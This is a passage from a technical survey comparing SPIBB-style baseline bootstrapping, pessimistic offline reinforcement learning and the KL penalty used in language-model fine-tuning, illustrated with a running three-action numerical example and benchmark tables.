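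In the three-action example, A, B and C have counts of 80, 18 and 2, so their weights in the budget are 0.11, 0.24 and 0.71, leaving out a constant factor. Each unit of probability moved from A to B raises the estimated reward by 0.20 and uses 0.35 of budget, while each unit moved from A to C raises it by 0.50 and uses 0.82. C gives slightly more estimated reward per unit of budget, 0.61 against 0.58, so an exact optimiser uses the budget on C. With a budget of 0.1, it raises C's probability from 2% to 14%, and the true value falls from 0.526 to 0.489. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 would have left C's probability unchanged and reached 0.670. The budget limits the loss when the learner shifts probability to an action whose estimate is high by luck, but it doesn't prevent the shift.

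Nadjahi and colleagues also give a faster, approximate algorithm. It moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the one with the most improvement per unit of its own uncertainty. In this example it picks B, since B's ratio of 0.20/0.24 is higher than C's 0.50/0.71. It does better than the exact algorithm here because it happens to give more weight to C's uncertainty.

In experiments, Nadjahi and colleagues found that Soft-SPIBB performed better than SPIBB both on average and in its worst runs. Scholl and colleagues also found that the approximate Soft-SPIBB algorithm performed better than both versions of SPIBB on their two benchmarks.

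### Why the safety proof failed

Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, under an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next. For every state and action, the average uncertainty of the next state-action pair, when the baseline chooses the next action, must be at most κ times the current uncertainty, for some constant κ below 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, average uncertainty may grow by no more than about 5% per step. The assumption keeps errors from building up faster than discounting shrinks them.

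Scholl and colleagues showed that a very simple problem violates the assumption. A single action in the starting state leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Suppose n is 4 and the dataset has 100 visits to the start, so each end state gets about 25. Uncertainty is proportional to 1/√count, so it is 0.1 at the start and 0.2 at the end. It doubles, while the assumption allows it to grow by only 5%. In general it grows by a factor of at least √n, and an uneven split of the visits raises the average uncertainty further. Two end states are enough to break the assumption for any discount factor above 0.71, and a large enough n breaks it for any lower one.

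This is an ordinary case, since data becomes sparser whenever a process can go in several directions. Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on randomly generated problems from Nadjahi and colleagues' own benchmark. For discount factors above 0.6, they never found a baseline and dataset that satisfied it for every pair.

The counterexample disproves the assumption behind the guarantee, so the guarantee is no longer proven. It doesn't show Soft-SPIBB producing a bad policy, because with only one action there is only one possible policy.

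### The repaired algorithm

Nadjahi and colleagues' second theorem avoids the assumption but requires the new policy to be "advantageous". This means that in every state, following the new policy for one step and then the baseline must look at least as good as following the baseline throughout. Their algorithms meet this condition only if they stop after one round of improvement.

Scholl and colleagues built the condition into the algorithm. They also had to correct the theorem, because its proof applied a bound for averages of independent observations to values computed from the estimated model. Their version estimates the value of each pair by averaging the total rewards observed after the baseline took that action. If the observed totals for each pair are independent, the loss is at most ε × G_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible total reward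 in absolute value.

This proof needs only one number per state-action pair, the value of taking the action and then following the baseline, rather than a whole distribution over next states. The factor 2^|X| therefore disappears. In the 100-state example, with total rewards of at most 1, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a budget of 0.005. Switching a state completely from one action to another then takes about 2.9 million records of each action, compared with 21 million under the two-successor bound. With only 10,000 records of each, the learner may still move about 6% of the probability from one action to the other.

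Scholl and colleagues tested how useful such guarantees are on Wet Chicken, a simulated river with 25 positions and five actions. A boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. They asked for a guarantee that the learned policy would score at most 8 points below the baseline. The baseline scores about 30, and the best policy scores 43.

They left SPIBB out of this test because it would have needed a threshold of 1,832,114. The formula gives that figure for δ = 0.95, a confidence of only 5%. At the intended δ = 0.05, it gives about 2.07 million, which strengthens their reason for leaving SPIBB out.

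They ran the repaired algorithm with two different bounds on the estimation error. The simpler one uses only the counts, while the other also uses the variance of the observed rewards and is tighter when that variance is low. The third method, DUIPI, lowers each action's estimated value according to an estimate of its variance, which makes it a form of pessimism. The table gives the average score of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs:

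| Recorded steps | Repaired, counts only | Repaired, with variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The baseline scored 29.5 here, and the guaranteed score for both repaired versions was 21.5. A million steps is an average of 8,000 for each of the 125 state-action pairs, yet the count-based version had gained less than 3 of the roughly 13 points available. The guarantees held in every run, which suggests that they are looser than they need to be. DUIPI looks much better, but its guarantee depends on an approximate variance and assumes that the values are normally distributed.

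### Sharing records between states

Less data is also needed if each record informs predictions for more than one state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) does this for states that consist of several features. In its example, a controller heats three rooms in a row. The first room's next temperature depends on the current temperatures of the first two rooms but not the third, so the learner can predict it from all records in which the first two temperatures match. SPIBB then copies the baseline only if one of the relevant parts of the model has too few records.

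The theory replaces the number of states in 2^|X| with the number of values a single feature can take, but it also multiplies the required count by the square of the number of features, which can cancel the gain. In one test problem with eight machines and 256 states, at δ = 0.1 and equal accuracy, the formula requires at least about twice as many records for each piece of the model as the ordinary formula does for each state-action pair. The saving comes from pooling records from many states for each piece.

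In practice it was considerable. On Taxi, a simulated driving task with 500 states, the factored version of SPIBB improved on the baseline with 20 trajectories, while the ordinary version needed 50. With 50 trajectories, the results were:

| Method | Mean score | Score at the worst 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Factored SPIBB | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Plain learner with factored model | 5.6 | −4.7 |

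Of these four methods, the plain learner with the factored model did best on both measures. A factored form of the SPIBB variant that can cut rare actions had a lower mean, −1.1, but a slightly better score at the worst 1%, −4.3. With only a few trajectories, the plain learner was unsafe, so copying the baseline still helped. By 50 trajectories, most of the benefit came from the better model.

Factoring also helps when the baseline always takes the same action in a given state. Ordinary SPIBB can't change such a baseline, because every alternative has a count of zero. A factored learner can estimate the effects of an untried action from other states where the baseline did take it. When Simão and Spaan tested such a baseline on the eight machines, only the factored methods improved on it. These methods require the user to know in advance which features affect which.

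*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses a different kind of prior knowledge, namely that the same unknown probability occurs in many places. On a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. The user has to specify which actions share probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. The learner adds up the counts of all matching pairs and compares the total with the threshold. On the gridworld and on a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent, pooling the counts this way cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100.

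The paper also removes some actions before looking at any data. It computes the return the learner can guarantee in a state under the worst random outcomes, and the return an action could bring under the best ones. If an action's best case is below the guaranteed return, no optimal policy uses it. This saved a factor of about 100 on Taxi and Pac-Man but removed nothing in the other three environments. A more exact test was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve.

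Pooling adds a risk that the threshold does not capture, because a wrong estimate is now wrong in every state that shares it. The paper argues that its method is guaranteed to do at least as well as ordinary SPIBB, but in three of the five environments some of its runs fell below the baseline, and by more than ordinary SPIBB's did. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in rock-paper-scissors. The paper notes that all the losses stayed within the allowed margin, but on Taxi that margin was about 2,895 points. In Simão and Spaan's Taxi experiment, only about 31 points separated the baseline from the best method in the table.

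### Neural networks and online training

None of these methods works directly on images, where a dataset rarely contains the same state twice. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends part of the theory to neural networks, but for online training, in which the learner keeps collecting new data with its current policy. The baseline there is the policy from the previous update, so it changes throughout training.

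Two other quantities take the place of counts. One is the average error of a learned world model, a network that predicts rewards and next states, measured on the situations the current policy visits. The other is D, the largest ratio between an action's new probability and its current one. The true improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the world model, minus

ζ = L × (reward error/γ + K × transition error) × [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)],

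where L is the average length of an episode and K measures how sharply values change between similar states in the world model.

An average error can be small despite large mistakes about rare situations, because those situations contribute little to the average. The limit on D makes this tolerable, since a policy that changes only slightly will still rarely reach those situations. SPIBB's proof relies on a similar idea, that an error matters less when both policies encounter it equally often.

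D has to stay below 1/γ, so at γ = 0.95 no action's probability may rise by more than about 5% in one update. For example, an action with a probability of 2% could reach only 2.1%. The last bracket in the formula rises from about 53 when D is 1.02 to about 440 when D is 1.05, so the guarantee weakens quickly near the limit. Small steps are less of a handicap online than offline, because the learner can gather new data after each one.

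The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, enforces the limit only approximately. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method that removes the incentive to move probabilities outside a set range but doesn't forbid it. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both PPO and a version of PPO with a world model whose effect on the policy was not controlled in this way. Delgrange and colleagues also tried training the policy entirely on trajectories simulated by the world model, which is closer to what the theorem describes. That version learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the comparison methods.

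## How does pessimistic offline reinforcement learning treat rarely tried actions?

Pessimistic methods let the learner choose any policy but lower an action's estimated value when there is little data on it. SPIBB instead restricts which policies the learner may choose and leaves the estimated values alone. Scholl and colleagues use this difference to sort safe policy improvement algorithms into two families.

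### A penalty that shrinks with the count

The simplest version gives each action a score and takes the action with the highest one:

score = observed mean − c/√count.

The constant c sets the strength of the pessimism. If c is large enough, the true mean is unlikely to be below the score, which is why statisticians call the score a lower confidence bound. With c = 1, the three-action example looks like this:

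| Action | Count | Observed mean | Penalty | Score | True mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.388 | 0.50 |
| B | 18 | 0.70 | 0.236 | 0.464 | 0.68 |
| C | 2 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.20 |

The learner always takes B and earns 0.68, the most any policy can earn. SPIBB earned 0.670 because it kept taking C 2% of the time.

The learner takes B for any c between 0.64 and 1.61. Below that range it takes C, as the plain learner does, and above it takes A and earns 0.50, slightly less than the baseline's 0.526. As c grows, the observed rewards matter less, and the learner eventually takes whichever action has the highest count.

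*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) derives c from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. For rewards between 0 and 1, c = √(log(2|A|/δ)/2), where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability that some estimate is off by more than its penalty. With δ = 0.05, c is 1.55 and the learner still chooses B, but only by 0.335 to 0.327. The convenient choice c = 1 corresponds to δ = 0.81, or 19% confidence. One of the paper's theorems sets δ to one over the number of records. Here that gives c = 1.79, and the learner chooses A.

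The guarantee assumes that every observed mean is within its penalty of the true mean. Then the chosen action is worth at least its score, and no other action has a higher score. Each other action's score is at most twice its penalty below its true mean. So the chosen action is worth at least as much as any other action, minus twice *that other action's* penalty. Poor data on C therefore cannot spoil the comparison with B, as it can for the plain learner.

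### Pessimistic value iteration

With many steps, the learner also has to be pessimistic about where an action leads. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, do this with pessimistic value iteration, for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

1. Start at the last step, after which there is nothing left to earn.
2. For each state and action, use the data to estimate the reward plus the average value of the next state.
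3. Subtract a penalty Γ that bounds the error of this estimate. If the result is negative, or more than the remaining steps could possibly earn, move it to the nearest possible value.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the state's value.
5. Go back one step and repeat from 2.

The penalties also carry over to earlier actions, so a well-sampled action loses value if it leads to a state in which every action is poorly sampled.

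The main theorem says that if the penalties really do bound all the errors at once, which must happen with probability at least 1 − ξ, then

value(best) − value(new) ≤ 2 × (the sum of the penalties Γ that the best policy meets on its path, on average).

If the best policy takes ten steps and incurs a penalty of 0.02 at each, the new policy is at most 0.4 worse. The theorem gives no useful guarantee when the best policy depends on an action missing from the data, because the penalty for that action is too large.

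To prove this, Jin and colleagues split the loss into errors on the new policy's path and errors on the best policy's path. The first kind causes the optimizer's curse, because the same data produce both the errors and the choice of path. Subtracting Γ removes this kind's contribution to the loss, because it leaves no value too high. The second kind remains, and a value on the best path can be too low by as much as 2Γ, with Γ from sampling error and Γ from the penalty. They also prove that no method can do much better on problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

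The theorem holds for data collected by any policy, even one that changed during collection, as long as the records come from the same environment. SPIBB's proof, by contrast, requires the baseline to have produced the data.

### Concentrability and the price in data

The theorem measures coverage by penalties along a path. A more common measure is concentrability, the largest ratio between how often a target policy visits a state and action and how often the data do:

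C(π) = the maximum over states and actions of [π's share of visits / the data's share of visits].

In the three-action example, the concentrability is 1/0.80 = 1.25 for always taking A, 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 for always taking B, and 1/0.02 = 50 for always taking C. The baseline has a concentrability of 1 because it produced the data. If the target policy takes an action that never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite.

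Much of the earlier theory required a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, which here means 50 or more. Rashidinejad and colleagues need it only for the policy they compare against. For a single decision they prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the pessimistic learner loses at most

2 × √(C × log(2|A|/δ) / N)

against the best action, where N is the total number of records and must be at least 8C × log(1/δ). To come within 0.05 of B with 90% confidence, the formula asks for about 43,000 records. If C were the best action, it would ask for about 383,000.

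The same analysis works when the target is some other action, so the learner competes with any target that the data cover, optimal or not. They prove this for single decisions and note that their other results extend to arbitrary comparison policies.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) reports that, for problems with many states and rewards of at most 1, the best methods need on the order of |X| × C / ((1 − γ)³ε²) records in total, where |X| is the number of states and ε is the allowed loss. The previous section's example had 100 states, γ = 0.95 and a margin of one tenth of the maximum value. For that example the expression equals 200,000 × C, while SPIBB's standard formula required 100 million records of each state-action pair. This comparison favors pessimism because the expression leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be very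 large. For example, when Rashidinejad and colleagues go from one state to several, the factor multiplying the logarithm in their squared penalty rises from 1/2 to 2,000. But the pessimistic total also grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of states, while SPIBB's standard total grows roughly with the square of that number.

### Competing with the baseline

Since the baseline covers itself perfectly, a pessimistic learner also has a performance guarantee relative to the baseline, though a different one from SPIBB's. When SPIBB copies an action's probability, the error in that action's value cancels out of the comparison with the baseline. Without this cancellation, a pessimistic learner may fall short of the baseline by up to twice the average penalty on the baseline's own actions. With c = 1.55 in the three-action example, that margin is 0.45. SPIBB's margin for the same 100 records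 is much wider, at 4.03, largely because its formula was built for problems with many states. The pessimistic learner's margin is still wide enough to permit the switch to A.

In exchange, the pessimistic learner may move far from the baseline when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose A and B both had an observed mean of 0.20. With c = 1, C's score of 0.293 would be the highest, so the learner would always take C, based on just two good trials. SPIBB would still take C only 2% of the time for any threshold above 2. Which policy is better depends on C's true value.

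### Is pessimism really the best rule?

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved a result that seems to undercut the case for pessimism. They studied single decisions and rules that add a multiple of 1/√count to each action's observed mean. A negative multiple is pessimistic, zero gives the plain learner, and a positive multiple is optimistic, which favours rarely tried actions. For a given set of counts, they compared each rule's loss on its own worst possible problem. Every rule in a wide range, including the plain and optimistic ones, came within a logarithmic factor of the smallest worst-case loss any method can achieve.

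This is because the worst case includes problems where the best action has almost no data. If C's true mean were 0.95 instead of 0.20, the plain learner would be right to take C, and the pessimistic learner would lose 0.27 by taking B. Two trials are not enough for any method to tell these situations apart.

No rule can be close to the best on every individual problem, either. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has problems on which its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another reasonable rule.

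The remaining case for pessimism depends on which problems a learner is likely to face. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has plenty of data. This condition is easier to meet than the one for optimism, which needs plenty of data on *all* the actions worse than some good one. Suppose that five of ten actions, picked at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one record each. The bound on the pessimistic rule's loss is then lower than the optimistic rule's in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. With only two actions, neither rule has an advantage. This compares bounds, not actual losses, but in simulations pessimism also did better on a growing share of problems as the number of actions rose. Data from a sensible baseline should favour pessimism further, since such a baseline tries good actions more often than a random selection would.

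Xiao and colleagues also compare each rule's loss with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. By this standard, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the plain and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

The plain and pessimistic learners differ most when the data are known to cover the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider problems where more than 90% of the records come from that action. For any dataset size N of at least 500, the plain learner loses nearly 0.3 on average on at least one such problem, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Liu proves that the plain learner fails similarly when the objective also includes a KL penalty. These results are consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues, whose worst case also covers problems with poor coverage of the best action.

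Even with good coverage, pessimism can do worse than simple imitation. If the best action supplies more than half the data, the learner can take the most common action. With 100 records and a best action that supplies 80% of them, the chance of choosing the wrong action this way is below one in a billion, whereas the bound for pessimism falls only as 1/√N, where N is the number of records. In the three-action example, however, taking the most common action selects A and misses B. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, when there is only one state, no single penalty setting is optimal both when the best action supplies most of the data and when it does not. With two or more states and no later steps to plan for, pessimism with a single penalty setting is optimal at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors.

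### Two simple versions: RaMDP and R-MIN

RaMDP, from the gridworld comparison, replaces each estimated reward by

estimated reward − κ/√count

and then solves the adjusted problem as if it were the real one. For a single decision, this is the lower confidence bound with c = κ. Over many steps the charges add up along the path.

R-MIN assigns the worst possible value to any action whose count is at or below a threshold. Scholl and colleagues made it by inverting R-MAX, an algorithm that encourages exploration by assuming that unfamiliar actions are as good as possible. The worst possible value is R_min/(1 − γ), the discounted total from receiving the lowest reward forever, which is 0 in the three-action example. With a threshold of 10, only C drops to 0, and the learner takes B. With a threshold of 50, B drops as well, and the learner takes A and earns 0.50. SPIBB with the same threshold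 leaves the baseline policy unchanged and earns 0.526.

Actions that never appear in the dataset need separate treatment. DUIPI, the variance-based method Scholl and colleagues tested, sometimes chose them because it estimated their outcomes from a prior assumption instead of from data. Scholl and colleagues banned such actions wherever an alternative existed, and performance improved greatly.

Whether RaMDP or SPIBB does better depends on the quality of the baseline. Laroche and colleagues tested both on randomly generated problems with baselines of different strengths. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best policy, RaMDP and the plain learner did best, on average and in their worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way there, so that a bad policy could fall further below it, RaMDP still did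 well on average, but only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

### When pessimism ignores the goal

Pessimism steers the learner towards familiar situations, which may not be the ones the baseline leads to. In the SPIBB gridworld, for example, the only reward is for reaching the far corner. Robust MDP, which plans for the worst environment consistent with the data, learned to stay in the centre of the grid, where the dataset had the most records. It therefore gave up a reward that the baseline regularly earned.

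When a move has few records, the set of plausible environments allows large errors in both its reward and its destination. In the worst of these environments, a rarely tried move near the goal might carry a penalty or lead somewhere else, while a familiar move in the centre can do little harm. Planning for the worst case therefore favours wandering among well-sampled cells, even though this earns nothing.

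RaMDP failed in a similar way when its penalty was too strong. Laroche and colleagues found that κ = 0.003 worked very well on the grid, but at 0.002 or below RaMDP behaved like the plain learner, and at 0.004 or above it also stayed away from the goal. On the helicopter task, they tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 without success. Like SPIBB's threshold, κ cannot be tuned safely from a fixed dataset alone.

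The guarantees don't rule out this failure, because they allow the new policy to fall short of a covered policy by up to twice the summed penalties. On a small dataset, that sum can easily exceed the 0.4 that the baseline earns.

### Relative pessimism

The remedy is to be pessimistic about the *difference* between the new policy and the baseline, as Petrik and colleagues were. This can change the choice even for a single decision. Suppose each action's true mean could lie anywhere within c/√count of its observed mean. Absolute pessimism picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Relative pessimism picks the one with the highest worst-case gain over the baseline. In the three-action example they give:

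| c | Absolute: probabilities of A, B, C | True value | Relative: probabilities of A, B, C | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 | 0, 0.18, 0.82 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.680 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.526 |

With c = 2, relative pessimism keeps the baseline, and absolute pessimism falls slightly below it. With c = 1, relative pessimism misses the improvement from shifting probability from A to B, because the estimated gain is 0.20 per unit and the possible errors in A and B add up to 0.35. With c = 0.5, the ranges are too narrow to contain C's true mean, and neither version is safe. So relative pessimism reliably avoids doing worse than the baseline only when the ranges are wide enough to contain the true means, and on small datasets it may give up real improvements.

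Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a method that works with neural networks, ATAC. It trains two networks against each other. The actor is the policy. The critic is a function f that estimates the value of each action in each state. In every round, the critic is adjusted to minimise

The objective is the average value of f on the actor's actions minus its average value on the recorded actions, plus λ times a measure of how badly f fits the recorded rewards and next states.

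The actor then changes to maximise the first bracket. The critic supplies the least favourable comparison that still fits the data reasonably well, and λ sets how closely it has to fit.

Two facts together imply that, for any λ ≥ 0, the best actor is no worse than the policy that collected the data. First, if the actor copies that policy, the bracket is zero for every f, so the best actor can guarantee at least zero. Second, with the critic's choice of f, the bracket is at most 1 − γ times the actor's true gain over that policy. This is because the critic could choose the true value function, which fits the data perfectly and makes the bracket equal to the scaled true gain, so the critic's minimum cannot be higher. At λ = 0 the method ignores rewards and amounts to imitation.

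The argument assumes that the critic's function class contains the true values, that the actor can represent the data-collecting policy, and that training finds the best actor. With finite data, it also allows for some error, which vanishes as the dataset grows, provided that λ grows more slowly than the number of records. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for a well-chosen λ, ATAC also competes with any policy that the data cover.

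The tests used D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs, mostly from simulated robots. On one dataset from a hopping robot, ATAC beat the data-collecting policy for values of λ from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of λ. On two other datasets, the absolute version scored below the data-collecting policy even with a tuned λ (46.5 against 64.7, and 39.7 against 64.3). ATAC scored 111.9 and 94.8.

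The promise did not hold on datasets of human demonstrations, or on data partly generated by imitating them. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the human data scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1. No other method in the comparison beat the demonstrators either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent what the humans did, which would have left it unable to fall back on their behavior.

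### What does the work in deep methods?

Counts are rarely usable in large problems, so deep offline methods approximate pessimism in other ways. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of recorded ones. The bracketed term in ATAC also contrasts the policy's actions with recorded ones. Behaviour regularisation instead changes the actor, penalising it for departing from the policy that collected the data. In TD3+BC, for example, the actor maximises the critic's value minus the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains its critic only on recorded actions, so it does not need to estimate the values of unfamiliar ones at that stage.

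Averaging the scores in Cheng and colleagues' comparison over nine walking, running and hopping datasets of medium or mixed quality gives:

| Method | Where the caution enters | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-collecting policy | – | 46 |
| CQL | critic | 67 |
| TD3+BC | actor | 70 |
| ATAC, absolute version | critic | 72 |
| IQL | critic and actor | 77 |
| ATAC | critic, relative to the data | 88 |

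These numbers are not enough to tell which kind of caution is better. Cheng and colleagues took the scores of CQL, TD3+BC and IQL from other papers, and they chose λ for ATAC by testing policies in the simulator, which a truly offline learner cannot do.

More recent evidence comes from varying the strength of a single component. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, trained TD3+BC on nine robot datasets with different weights on staying near the recorded actions. They also trained chains of four actors, in which the first stays near the data and each later one stays near its predecessor. The average scores were:

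| Pull towards the data | TD3+BC | Chain of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Medium | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Weak | 19.3 | 41.4 |

With TD3+BC, weakening the pull cut the score by more than two thirds, so much of the method's performance depended on it. The chain's advantage also suggests that staying close to the data matters. Each actor in the chain takes only a quarter of the total step, so the first stays much closer to the data than the matching TD3+BC actor. In the medium range, this first actor already averaged about 71, and the three later ones added about 9 points. Only the first actor supplies actions for training the critic, so the critic learned from more familiar actions even though the final policy moved further from the data. The gain does not seem to come from anchoring each actor to its predecessor, since the average score barely changed when Choi and colleagues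 anchored all the later actors to the first one instead.

The actor still needed to be restrained even with a cautious critic. Choi and colleagues also kept IQL's critic and varied only how they derived a policy from it. On two datasets of expert behaviour, a policy that copied recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones, kept a high score. A policy that searched for actions with a high estimated value failed at the same nominal step size, though the two step sizes are not strictly comparable. They did not vary the strength of a CQL-style penalty, so these experiments don't show how much a conservative critic contributes on its own.

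## What does the KL penalty do when a language model is fine-tuned?

SPIBB and pessimistic methods use the dataset to decide where to be careful, while the KL penalty uses only the reference model.

### The objective and its solution

For one prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(y) over π's responses − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here r(y) is the estimated reward of response y, π_ref is the reference model, and the temperature β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses sampled from π. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise.

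This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, both derive. The argument takes four steps:

1. Write r(y) as β × log exp(r(y)/β), so that the reward and the penalty are both logarithms. Then J(π) is −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))].
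2. The denominators π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper policy, π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. In terms of π*, the objective is J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).
4. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*. So π* is the best policy.

Each response's probability is therefore its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with an estimated reward above β log Z become more likely, and those below it become less likely. When β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches that of the plug-in learner.

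The formula gives only the end point of training, not how training gets there. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a basic training method can need exponentially many steps to reach a nearly optimal reward, even with this penalty and exact gradients. Periodically resetting the reference can reduce this problem.

### The Bayesian reading

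Korbak and colleagues point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 45% chance, the ratio of the first text's probability to the second's is twice as large under π* as under the reference model.

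The Bayesian view explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring response, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward, so the penalty has a purpose unrelated to sparse data. They also admit that the Bayesian view helps little in choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence holds in a limit and only suggests what happens in practice.

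Although the update is called Bayesian, it treats r(y) as exact and doesn't allow for uncertainty about the reward. In the three-action example, C gave a reward of 1 on both of its tries. A Bayesian estimate of C's success rate, starting from a uniform prior, would be 0.75 after two successes in two tries and 0.99 after eighty in eighty. The KL solution uses 1.00 in both cases.

### A penalty without a count

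The KL penalty includes neither a data count nor a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. If two responses have the same reference probability and the same estimated reward, the KL solution gives them the same probability, even if one estimate is based on a thousand ratings of similar responses and the other on none. SPIBB and pessimistic methods would treat the two responses differently.

Applying the formula to the three-action example gives these results:

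| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Estimated reward | KL from baseline | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.21, 0.03 | 0.557 | 0.006 | 0.528 |
| 0.5 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.572 | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| 0.2 | 0.52, 0.32, 0.16 | 0.643 | 0.29 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.16, 0.26, 0.58 | 0.843 | 1.80 | 0.372 |
| 0.05 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.993 | 3.74 | 0.211 |

The baseline earns 0.526. At β = 0.5 the new policy hardly improves on it, and at β = 0.1 it does much worse. No value of β gets above 0.529, whereas SPIBB reached 0.670 and pessimism 0.680 with suitable settings. The policy would do better by choosing B more often, and B's estimated reward is 0.20 higher than A's. But C's estimate is 0.30 higher than B's, so any β small enough to move much probability to B also multiplies C's probability by a large factor.

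Whether a given β works well depends on luck. If both tries of C had failed, the policy at β = 0.1 would almost never take C and would earn 0.612. With two successes it earns 0.372. The policy would be the same if C had succeeded 2,000 times out of 2,000, even though switching to C would then clearly be right.

The penalty limits how much any response's probability can rise. If all estimated rewards lie within a range of 1, no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(1/β), because the normalizing constant Z is at least exp(lowest reward/β). This factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,026 at β = 0.1. If a response that the reference model writes one time in a million has an estimated reward of 1 and everything else has 0, its probability rises to about 7 in a million at β = 0.5 and to 2.2% at β = 0.1. The limit applies equally to good responses, so a β that holds back rare responses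 with overestimated rewards also holds back rare responses that are excellent.

### When reference probability can stand in for a count

The penalty doesn't use counts, but it may still track them indirectly. If n rated responses are independent samples from the reference model, the expected count of a response is n times its reference probability. In the three-action example, the expected counts are 100 × 0.80 = 80, 100 × 0.18 = 18 and 100 × 0.02 = 2, the same as the actual counts. For language models, the calculation makes sense only for groups of similar responses.

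Under this condition, the KL divergence is also linked to concentrability. The penalty for always taking an action is β × log(1/its reference probability), where 1/its reference probability is the concentrability of that choice. The penalty is 0.22β for always taking A, 1.71β for B and 3.91β for C, so it is largest for the least-tested action.

Whether reference probability tracks coverage depends on where the reward data came from. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, train a reward model on comparisons between responses, and then run reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Reference probability tracks coverage if the compared responses are unfiltered samples from the fine-tuned model, on prompts like those used in reinforcement learning. It can be a very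 poor guide if the responses come from other models, from people, or from an earlier version of the model. Suppose the reference model uses some style of answer 30% of the time, but another model wrote the 10,000 rated responses and used that style 0.1% of the time. The data then contain about 10 examples of the style, rather than the 3,000 we would expect from the reference probability.

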